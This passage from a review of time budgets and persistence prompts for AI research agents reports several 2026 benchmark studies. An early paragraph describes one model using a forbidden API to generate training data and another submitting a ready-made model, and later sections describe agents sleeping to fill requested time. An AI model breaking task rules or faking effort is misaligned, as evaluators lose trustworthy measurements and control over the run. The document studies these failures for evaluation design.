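An agent that cannot end its run and has nothing useful to do may sleep, repeat checks it has already made, or keep asking whether a training job has finished. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a job takes three hours and the agent checks it every two minutes, which makes 90 calls to the model. If each call resends a conversation of 50,000 tokens, the agent processes 4.5 million tokens just to learn that the job has finished, and the 90 replies take up room in its context.

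*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) avoids repeated checks on running jobs by telling the agent to end its turn as soon as it has submitted a job. The scaffold wakes it when the job is done. The agent therefore stops often, and none of these stops is premature. Answering each stop with "please continue" would lead the agent to check on its jobs again, so a continuation message should depend on whether a job is still running.

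Keeping an agent working longer costs more. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour run of o1 in IterativeAgent costs $400 in API credits per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Three runs per paper cost $24,000 before grading. If cost grew in proportion to time, the 36-hour version would have cost about $800 more per paper for its extra 1.6 points.

Keeping a failing agent at work also gives it more opportunities to break rules. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged about two and a half hours into a run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate training data. After several failed attempts at training, it used the API for that purpose at about the seventh hour. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of its context. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, submitted a ready-made model after its own attempts had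 produced garbage. Neither case shows that persistence prompts cause cheating.

### Keeping the best version

An agent that goes on editing can replace a good solution with a worse one. This failure has a simple remedy, which is to save the best version so far and submit that one:

```
after each experiment:
    if score(candidate) > best_score:
        best = copy of candidate
        best_score = score(candidate)
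at the enforced limit:
    submit best
```

If four successive versions score 0.31, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.12, an agent following the rule submits the second and gets 0.44, instead of submitting the last and getting 0.12. The evaluator can therefore prolong a run without lowering the measured score, but the extra hours cost money and may be wasted.

The rule requires a score that the scaffold can compute during the run, such as the one from PostTrainBench's evaluation script. PaperBench's rubric is hidden, so a scaffold could save copies every hour but would have no score for choosing which one to submit.

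When scores are noisy, the version with the highest score tends to look better than it is. If an agent tries 20 equally good versions and the measurement error is two points, the top scorer will look about 3.7 points too good on average, and the overestimate grows as the agent tries more versions. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* examined, nearly every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline, and the choice between them had to rest on a separate audit. Where fresh data are available, the evaluator can instead test the chosen version on examples that weren't used to select it.

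Always building on the current best also narrows the search. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* compares each result with the best so far, and the paper reports that this forces greedy hill-climbing and affects which hypotheses the agent proposes. A change that hurts at first but leads to an improvement two steps later will be rejected. The scaffold can avoid this by saving the best version for submission while letting the agent continue from any other, much as some variants of the speedrunning search go back to repair a broken script.

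## Telling an agent how much time is left

A scaffold can keep an agent working without telling it anything about the time, but the agent needs to know how much time is left to choose between a three-hour training job and a twenty-minute one. Even then, it can miss its deadline, or end exactly on time after spending the last hour idle.

### Why a language model has no clock

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing in this process measures seconds. The model doesn't run between calls, so if a training job takes three hours, the model's next input contains its own request followed directly by the job's output.

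Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the duration of a run as a sum over its steps:

total time = Σ (generation time of step i + tool time of step i)

The model can roughly gauge how much it has written, but generation time also depends on server speed, and the time a tool call takes depends on the job it runs. A one-line reply that starts a slow job can take longer than many pages of reasoning.

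An agent therefore has to infer the time from clues in its context. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) searched the logs of agents' runs and found such clues in every log. Test programs print how long they took, file listings and build logs include dates, and agents remark on how long a step should take. The length of the transcript is also a clue. In an early study of 200 runs in each of two scaffolds, the number of visible events correlated with the running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48.

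To find out how much agents depend on these clues, the researchers took finished runs of 23 tasks by three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They asked each model how long its own run had taken. With the clues left in the transcript, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time clues, the factor rose to 5.38. Astra's error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6. In 29 of its 46 answers, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best guess.

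The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' private reasoning, so the missing times may not explain all of the lost accuracy. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from multiple-choice science questions. On the other 13 tasks, the stripped estimates were off by factors of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable, so the agents could still roughly estimate time from the work itself.

### Four ways of supplying the time

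| Channel | What the agent receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total stated once | "You have eight hours" in the first message | The agent has to keep track by itself |
| Remaining time at every turn | "Two hours left" at the top of each new message | The figure goes out of date during a long job or a long stretch of reasoning |
| Periodic reminder | The same line, but only now and then | The latest figure may be old when the agent makes a decision |
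| Clock on request | A timer that the agent can run | The agent may not check it, or may check too late |

Starace and colleagues' original scaffold for the PaperBench benchmark sends the agent periodic reminders of the time, but the UK government's version, built in its evaluation framework Inspect, does not. Scores from the two are therefore not quite comparable, even for the same model and paper.

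In most research evaluations, an agent that is told its total time only once can still check the computer's clock. PostTrainBench makes this easier by providing a timer that calculates the time left. But a clock or timer helps only if the agent checks it. Ma and colleagues gave several models a timer and told them to use it while they solved mathematics and science problems. GPT-5.1 used it on 40% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and on 8% of the problems in each of two other sets. Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, used it on no more than 10% of the problems in any set.

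DeepSeek-V3.2 called the timer on every problem but didn't shorten its reasoning enough. When its time budget was three quarters of what it normally needed, it finished only a third of the AIME problems on time.

An agent can also check the time too late. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then began to pace itself against the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes.

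An agent that isn't told how much time is left may still try to find out. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation from September 2026 into agents that apparently came from internal OpenAI runs. The investigators reported that the agents used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end.

### Remaining time at every turn

The cleanest comparison between stating the total time once and giving a running countdown comes from a negotiation task rather than a research task. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model bargained over a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on seven issues, such as salary and vacation. Each side had a secret table of points, and some trades benefited both.

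The agents had no clock. To imitate speech, the program charged each message against the deadline at 150 words a minute, and the prompt disclosed this rate. In one version the agents learned the total time at the start and nothing more. In the other, each incoming message also began with a line such as "(137 seconds left)". The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations in each cell:

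| Deadline | Total stated once | Remaining time at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The countdown made agents more willing to accept offers. For an offer of the same value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the countdown. Offers didn't improve, and conversations didn't get longer. The effect also held without the simulated speech, where the countdown raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% under a 30-second deadline.

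Two control conditions help explain the result. In one, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the deadline with a limit of five to nine messages. The same model then closed 98% to 100% of its deals, so it could negotiate under a limit it could count.

In the other, they replaced the countdown with a fixed line saying that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. This produced even more deals than the countdown, although the line didn't give the time left and appeared from the second message on, when the deadline was often still minutes away. So besides not knowing the time, the model failed to act on a deadline unless something in the latest message prompted it to.

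In May 2026 the team tried two more additions to the one-time deadline. One repeated the total at every turn. The other told the agent to work out the elapsed time from the number of words exchanged. The team ran each test alongside fresh baselines, because results had drifted since the first experiment:

| Addition | Model | Total stated once | With the addition | With a countdown instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
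| Total repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Total repeated | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Total repeated | GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Time calculation | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Time calculation | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| Time calculation | GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total produced about a quarter of the countdown's gain for GPT-4.1, a fifth for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and none for GPT-5-mini, so the countdown does more than remind the model of the deadline. The calculation beat the countdown for one model and slightly hurt another. It would be hard to use in a research run because it relies on a fixed number of seconds per word, and training jobs have no comparable fixed rate.

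The benefit of a countdown also varies between models. Sehgal and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in five of the ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without the countdown, so we can learn little from its results about how well it tracks time. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off closed about 31% of deals either way.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to research. The negotiators failed by holding out too long, but research agents often stop too soon, so a line urging haste might make them submit even earlier. The negotiators also lost the whole deal when time ran out, while an evaluator such as Rank and colleagues can still grade whatever model the agent has left in the submission folder. The form of a time signal can probably matter as much as its content in research too, so an evaluator should report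 the exact line and how often the agent saw it.

### Asking an agent to work for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on longer work. They assembled 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to programming and using office software. Research is a small part of the set, with 12 tasks on reproducing published results from CORE-Bench, three from PaperBench and two from PostTrainBench.

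The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and added an instruction to the end of each prompt. It begins "Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}", with a duration such as 20 minutes filled in, and then gives the goal of completing the task "to the best of your ability" in that time. This is a persistence prompt as well as a time signal, since the agent is supposed to work for the whole period, not just finish within it.

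Each agent attempted every task three times, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the previous one, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. Agents could run past the requested time, because the only cutoff was a hidden one at twice the longest duration requested for the task. They could check the time with ordinary commands, or with a clock tool on exam questions, where they had no other tools. A timer that the agents could not access recorded how long they worked.

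| | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor between runtime and request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Growth in runtime for a request 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The last row comes from comparing runs of the same task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithm of the runtime against the logarithm of the request. If its slope is b, then

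growth in runtime = (growth in request)^b

A slope of 1 means that the agent works twice as long when asked to, and a slope of 0 means that the request makes no difference. The slopes were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. At a slope of 0.90, an agent asked to work 16 times as long works about 12.1 times as long. Comparing different tasks would have inflated the slopes, because the researchers asked for longer work on harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

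The share of runs that ended on time is a strict measure, because the 5% margin on a 75-second request is less than four seconds. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. A more useful measure of premature submission is the share of runs in which an agent worked for at least 95% of the requested time, which was 97% for Astra, 87% for Sol and 45% for Fable.

Astra and Sol look very different from the models in the early PaperBench runs, most of which often quit early. Astra and Sol are newer, and the request is more direct than PaperBench's. Either difference could explain the change.

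Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over time on 79% of the shortest requests, with a median runtime 1.8 times the requested time. It stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, with a median runtime of about 30% of the requested time.

Fable adjusted its working time much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope was 0.77 on five such benchmarks, including PaperBench and PostTrainBench, and 0.16 on the other 13. By the formula above, a request 16 times longer would make Fable work about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks and 1.6 times longer on the rest. The overall figure of 1.9 therefore probably understates how far it adjusts on research tasks. Fable could still stop well short of the requested time. On one programming-contest problem, it ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

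Since Fable ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in Codex, the scaffold could have caused the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 longer tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes:

| | Ended on time | Slope within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
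| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |

Switching scaffolds changed the slope by about 0.15, while the models differed by about 0.7 in either scaffold. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of Astra's lower on-time rate in Claude Code, but none of its misses there came from stopping early. This is good evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold here, at least for requests of up to 80 minutes.

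### On time but idle

An agent can use up its remaining time by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 158 Astra runs and found that in 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish its task and then used a sleep command to wait until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

The figure of 14 in 158, or 9%, includes exam questions. The same 14 sleeping runs make up 29% of the 49 Astra runs that ended on time on tasks requiring tools. In the last fifth of the time, the agent rechecked its work in 24 of the 49 runs and was still changing the result, or running a job it needed, in only 11. Sol slept in three of 13 such runs. Fable was still working in all four of its runs, but it rarely ended on time, so there are only four to compare.

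Most of these transcripts come from tasks with a definite end point, such as reproducing a published figure or fixing a system from the command line. An agent that has the right answer after ten minutes and must fill an hour has little to do except sleep. Sleeping is harder to justify on a task like PostTrainBench, where another training run could always help, but these counts don't show how often agents sleep there.

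Longer runs didn't change the score on most tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the longest run requested for each task with the shortest, which was typically a sixteenth as long. The score was the same on 62% of tasks with Fable, 63% with Sol and 64% with Astra. It rose on 23% to 25% and fell on the rest, roughly one task in eight.

Each agent attempted each task only once per request, so some of the rises and falls are due to chance. If the falls are mostly noise, a similar number of the rises may be too, and the share of tasks that benefited from more time would be closer to one in ten. Many of the tasks are also graded pass or fail, which cannot show a modest improvement. Extra time helped a great deal in one computer-use task, where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

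These results provide little evidence about research tasks, because PaperBench and PostTrainBench contribute only five tasks and several of the runs on them have no grade. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also used a single wording and always ran the models at maximum reasoning effort. The safest lesson for research evaluators is that an agent that runs for the full time hasn't necessarily worked for all of it, so they should search the log for sleep commands and repeated checks before counting the hours as effort.

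### Estimating how much is needed

An agent planning its time needs to know how long a task will take as well as how much time is left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of the 222 tasks, then compared the answers with separate runs that had no requested duration. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

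Fable's forecasts were too high on 63% of tasks, Astra's on 66% and Sol's on 83%. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though it came within a factor of 1.18 of a requested duration. Forecasting requires knowing how much work the task involves, whereas meeting a requested duration only requires keeping track of time.

The overestimates fit part of the Princeton team's explanation for early stopping, that agents expect work to take as long as it takes people. Two other results fit it less well. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long, so both models make some allowance for their own speed. Sol also overestimated more than Fable 5.1, with forecasts about three times too long on average compared with 1.3 times, but Fable was the one that stopped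 early on long requests.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error with other kinds of budget, mainly tokens. Five models worked without a budget limit on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for information, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers then replayed each run, stopping at every step to tell the model how much it had used so far and ask it either to estimate a range for how much more it needed or to declare the task impossible.

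In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated how much more text they would need to produce more often than they overestimated it. This is consistent with the forecasts in minutes, because an agent may underestimate how much text it will produce and overestimate how long that text takes to generate. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

The models were slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

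A research agent could apply the same judgment to drop a failing approach and use the time saved to try another. That seems more valuable than ending the run, although the experiment didn't include this option. The risk is that the agent gives up on an approach that might have worked, as the Princeton accuracy-alarm agent may have done.

### Budget signals and training

There is some evidence that a budget signal improves results on tasks that require tools, but it comes from counting tool calls rather than time. In *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Tengxiao Liu and colleagues added a plug-in that shows the model how many calls it has left. Ma and colleagues describe the method as effective, but object that a count of calls ignores how long each one takes. This objection is strong for machine learning research, where one call may read a file in a second and the next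 may train a model for five hours.

Ma and colleagues instead tried to train a sense of time into a model. They started with Qwen3-8B and had it imitate a large set of solutions that kept to a time budget. Then they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its attempts receive. With t for the time taken, T for the budget, r for the accuracy score, and f and λ as fixed weights, the reward was

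- 0 if t > T;
- f if the attempt was on time but wrong;
- f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T) if it was on time and at least partly right.

The sine term rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, so a correct answer earns more the closer it comes to using the whole budget. The term is already 0.71 at half the budget and flattens near the deadline, so small differences there matter little. The formula rewards elapsed time whether the agent is working or waiting, so an agent that found the answer early and slept until just before the deadline would collect almost the full bonus. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that control over runtime comes from training that emphasizes duration instructions, but it is unknown whether a reward of this kind led to Astra's sleeping.

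Ma and colleagues tested each stage of training with a budget of three quarters of the usual time. The figures are the percentage of problems finished on time, on AIME, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a set of easier mathematics problems (MATH):

| | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| After imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
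| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then the time-based reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. If the AIME set has its usual 30 problems, the time-based reward added a further gain of two problems. The reward's benefit is clearer when compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which undid much of what the model had learned about finishing on time. The trained model also reasoned for longer when it had a larger budget, which the untrained Qwen models hardly did.

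Lin and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they trained a small model to estimate its token budget on the box-pushing puzzles. Imitation alone raised its accuracy in judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. But after they added reinforcement learning, only 47% of the ranges it estimated contained the number of tokens it still needed. On a different kind of task, trained models received only 17% to 36% of the reward they had received on the original one. Training on puzzles or exam questions may therefore do little to help an agent judge how long a training job will take.

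Ma and colleagues included four small machine learning contests, with time budgets equal to one to five average rounds of writing and running code. Their trained model scored highest on all four. On leaf species classification, it reached 93.9% accuracy, against 32.0% for Qwen3-8B and 67.5% for GPT-5.1. Better use of time may explain these results, but the imitation stage of training also included about 500,000 data science examples. The larger models sometimes lost points by choosing complicated solutions that ran past the time limit.

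Extra time made little difference on these contests because the first few rounds of code often determined the final score. The limit of five rounds left little room for the slow improvement that *EdgeBench* recorded over 12 hours. In the text games that Ma and colleagues used for comparison, where each additional move can earn points, scores rose clearly with the budget.

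## How the stated time limit changes scores

A time limit can affect an agent's score in two ways. The scaffold ends the run at the enforced limit, and the agent loses whatever it hasn't finished. The agent also reads the stated limit at the start and may plan around it, for example by choosing a smaller experiment or leaving time for a final check. Evaluators usually change both limits together, so when a longer limit raises the score, it is hard to tell which one caused the increase.

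### Separating the stated limit from the enforced one

To compare four hours with eight, an evaluator would need four versions of the same evaluation. Let Y(s, e) be the mean score when the prompt states s hours and the scaffold ends the run after e hours:

| | Scaffold allows four hours | Scaffold allows eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt states four hours | Y(4, 4) | Y(4, 8) |
| Prompt states eight hours | Y(8, 4) | Y(8, 8) |

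effect of stating eight hours = Y(8, 8) − Y(4, 8)

effect of allowing eight hours = Y(8, 8) − Y(8, 4)

Each formula changes one limit and holds the other at eight hours, but holding the other at four could give a different answer. For example, an agent that expects eight hours may start a five-hour training job, and if the scaffold stops the run after four, the longer stated limit has hurt its score.

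An ordinary comparison of a four-hour evaluation with an eight-hour one uses only Y(4, 4) and Y(8, 8). Y(8, 4) is easy to estimate, because the evaluator can save a copy of the work four hours into an eight-hour run and grade that. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code, similarly applies cutoffs of 10 to 50 minutes to finished runs, but it counts every run still going at the cutoff as a failure. Agents that knew about the shorter deadline might have submitted something in time, so this method probably understates what they could do.

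Raising only the enforced limit does not help an agent that would have stopped before reaching the old one. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a basic web-search agent that could stop early answered at most 30.7% of its questions correctly, however far its budget rose above 30 tool calls.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran a full two-by-two experiment, though with tokens instead of hours. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, 136 short programs to repair, with four runs per program in each condition. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The table shows the share of runs that fixed the program:

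| | Budget not enforced | Budget enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Budget not stated | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| Budget stated | 76.5% | 57.9% |

Enforcing the budget lowered the model's score by 20 points. The score was 4.4 points higher when the model was also told its budget, but knowing the budget may not have caused the gain. A fifth condition replaced the budget sentence with an irrelevant one, which said that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. The model fixed 60.7% in that condition, and it did no better when told its budget.

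An agent with only two attempts has little to plan, so this is weak evidence about research runs that last for hours. The irrelevant sentence is still a useful warning for anyone comparing a prompt that states a limit with one that doesn't. Changing only the number in the stated limit avoids the problem.

### Eight hours instead of four

Cole and colleagues doubled the time limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from four hours to eight on two tasks, designing an electric aircraft and forecasting storm surges. Neither is among OWE-Bench's six machine learning tasks. The longer limit raised Opus's aircraft score by 14.3 points (95% CI 8.2 to 20.7) and its storm-surge score by 7.1 (3.6 to 10.5). Yet 38 of the 48 eight-hour aircraft runs and 40 of the 48 eight-hour storm-surge runs finished within four hours.

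The scaffold enforced whatever limit the prompt stated, so the stated and enforced limits changed together. Cole and colleagues argue that because no run reached its limit, "the only difference was the limit Opus was told". This is right in one sense. The cutoff never stopped a four-hour run, so a later cutoff would not have changed those runs, and Y(4, 8) should equal Y(4, 4). The whole gain is then the effect of stating eight hours when eight hours are available.

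It doesn't follow that stating eight hours would have helped as much with a four-hour cutoff. Ten aircraft runs and eight storm-surge runs went past four hours, and the cutoff would have ended them early. Could these long runs account for the whole gain? If the other 38 aircraft runs had scored no better than the four-hour runs, the ten long ones would have had to beat the four-hour average by

14.3 × 48 / 10 ≈ 69 points

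That would put their average at roughly 95 on a scale where 100 is the estimated ceiling. The eight long storm-surge runs would have needed to average about 87. Such scores are very unlikely, since only one of fourteen models' 112 leaderboard attempts at the aircraft task reached the ceiling. The shorter runs almost certainly improved too, but the long ones may have contributed part of the gain. Grading the long runs' work at the four-hour mark would show how much they contributed.

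On the aircraft task, Opus can make twelve test flights in a simulator, and it used all twelve in every run. It made the last flight after a median of 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. It usually submitted 15 to 20 minutes later, often with hours left, because it could no longer test its changes. So the longer limit led Opus to spend more time between flights, even though four hours was already plenty.

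With sixteen hours, Opus spaced the flights about four times as far apart and kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one. Its average working time rose from 2.5 hours to 8.9, and its score rose by 10.8 points (95% CI 2.1 to 19.3). The eight-hour runs took place three days before the sixteen-hour ones, so this comparison is slightly weaker than one that alternates the two.

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked on the aircraft for about 1.6 hours whether the limit was eight or sixteen hours, and its score hardly changed. The time worked is more informative than the scores here, because GLM-5.3's designs scored lower on average than the design it started with.

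### Does the agent work differently, or just for longer?

Cole and colleagues made a comparison close to Y(8, 4) against Y(4, 4) on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and rearranging the functions in a program. They graded full-length runs at the halfway point and compared them with finished runs that had half the time limit. The half-limit runs scored about one point lower, a difference well within the noise (95% CI −4.0 to 2.0).

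The agents, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, therefore got about as far in the same time under either stated limit. A longer stated limit would probably not have helped on these tasks unless the scaffold also allowed more time. Cole and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

In machine learning contests, by contrast, an agent's scores at the same point in a run differed noticeably depending on its total time limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested several limits on 29 contests from MLE-bench, using an agent that ran a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompts were almost identical apart from the limit, and the scaffold reported the remaining time whenever the agent ended a turn.

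Comparing scores at the same elapsed time holds the cutoff fixed, so the stated limit is the most likely cause of the difference. Brilliantov and colleagues think the agent divided its time differently between trying new approaches and refining old ones. They scored the best submission the agent had produced by then, chosen in hindsight, so the results don't show whether the agent would have picked it itself.

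The same team also tested whether more reminders of the limit would help, using GLM 5.2 with 24 hours per contest. The agent already had a tool for checking the remaining time. Adding messages at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit lowered its average result by 5.5 percentile points on the human leaderboards (95% CI 0.7 to 10.7). Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the messages distracted it. Countdowns helped several models in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, but that benefit may not carry over to long research runs.

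### The ranking depends on the limit

Cole and colleagues also ran six models on all 26 tasks at a range of limits, from 1/128 of the usual time to the full amount. At the median limit of eight hours, 1/128 is less than four minutes. These are the average normalized scores at six of the eight limits they tried:

| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
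| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit, and at an eighth both GPT models are ahead of Fable. At the full limit, Fable is clearly first, 10 points ahead of Astra. Doubling the limit from half to full added 11.1 points for Fable and 10.0 for Opus, but only 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol.

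The models also differed in how much of the limit they used:

| Model | Share of limit used | Runs cut off at 1/128 | Runs cut off at 1/16 | Runs cut off at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82–88% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95–106% | 90% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60–75% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95–106% | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56–94% | 21% | 4% | 0% |
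| GLM-5.3 | 74–103% | 62% | 19% | 1% |

Some shares exceed 100% because the scaffold checks the time only between turns.

On OWE-Bench's open-ended tasks, Opus and Fable stopped on their own after using a fairly constant share of the time limit, even though the longest limit was 128 times the shortest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable's predecessor to work for a set time, it adjusted its working time far less, except when the tasks were also open-ended.

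These figures also help separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of the stated time. The cutoff almost never stopped Opus, and it almost never stopped Fable when the limit was at least a sixteenth of the full limit, so their gains from longer limits depended on how they responded to the stated time. Astra's gains may come partly from the later cutoff, since the cutoff ended many of its runs, but the experiment can't measure how much. The curves of score against time therefore don't measure the same thing for all three models.

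The GPT models ran more of their commands in the background and kept working in the meantime, which may explain their lead at short limits. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with eight hours per task could give the agent one eight-hour run, or give it two four-hour runs and submit the better result. In 2024, the RE-Bench team found that the best split depended on the agent. According to a summary by Cole and colleagues, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts.

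In a randomized test on five tasks, Cole and colleagues gave Opus and Sol either one run with the full time limit or two runs with half the limit each. With two runs, the submission was whichever result scored better on the practice cases. The single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher (95% CI 4.2 to 7.2).

The difference combines a loss and a gain. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length run, and having two to choose from won back 4.0. Even a perfect choice between the two would have left them 3.4 points behind. The results by task, in points before the rescaling that OWE-Bench applies for its leaderboard, were:

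| Task | Loss from half the time | Gain from choosing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a language model to longer texts | −17.8 | +5.1 | −12.7 |
| Designing concrete buildings | −9.8 | +2.8 | −7.0 |
| Designing an aircraft | −10.9 | +4.7 | −6.2 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | −1.3 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Rearranging functions in a program | −5.5 | +5.3 | −0.1 |

Only the first of these is a machine learning task, and it had the largest loss. That is a reason not to split the budget for model training, but the evidence comes from one task with an eight-hour limit.

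Halving the time limit lowered scores for Opus and Sol for different reasons. Sol used more than 97% of the limit in most of its half-length runs, so it probably lost working time to the cutoff. Opus never ran out of time but still scored about 10 points lower on average. An evaluator who splits a time budget into shorter runs also shortens the limit stated in the instructions, which may cause some of the drop in scores.

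*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why some of RE-Bench's agents did better with short attempts. In this study, language models wrote and tested programs to control simulated robots. On the hardest set of tasks, it compared one two-hour session with the best of three 40-minute sessions. Two models typically had their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, and did slightly better with the short sessions. The other three needed about an hour or more, and scored 5 to 24 points lower with the short sessions. This suggests that short attempts are worthwhile only if the agent can get something working within one of them.

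The best way to split a budget may also lie between one long run and many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), three sessions with Kimi K2.7 beat both one long session and ten short ones on a total budget of 100 million tokens. They led the single session by 264 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which would normally mean winning about 82% of direct comparisons. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), runs of 10 to 20 iterations similarly did better than runs of one iteration or 30 for the same total budget. Cole and colleagues compared only one run with two, so they may have missed a better split.

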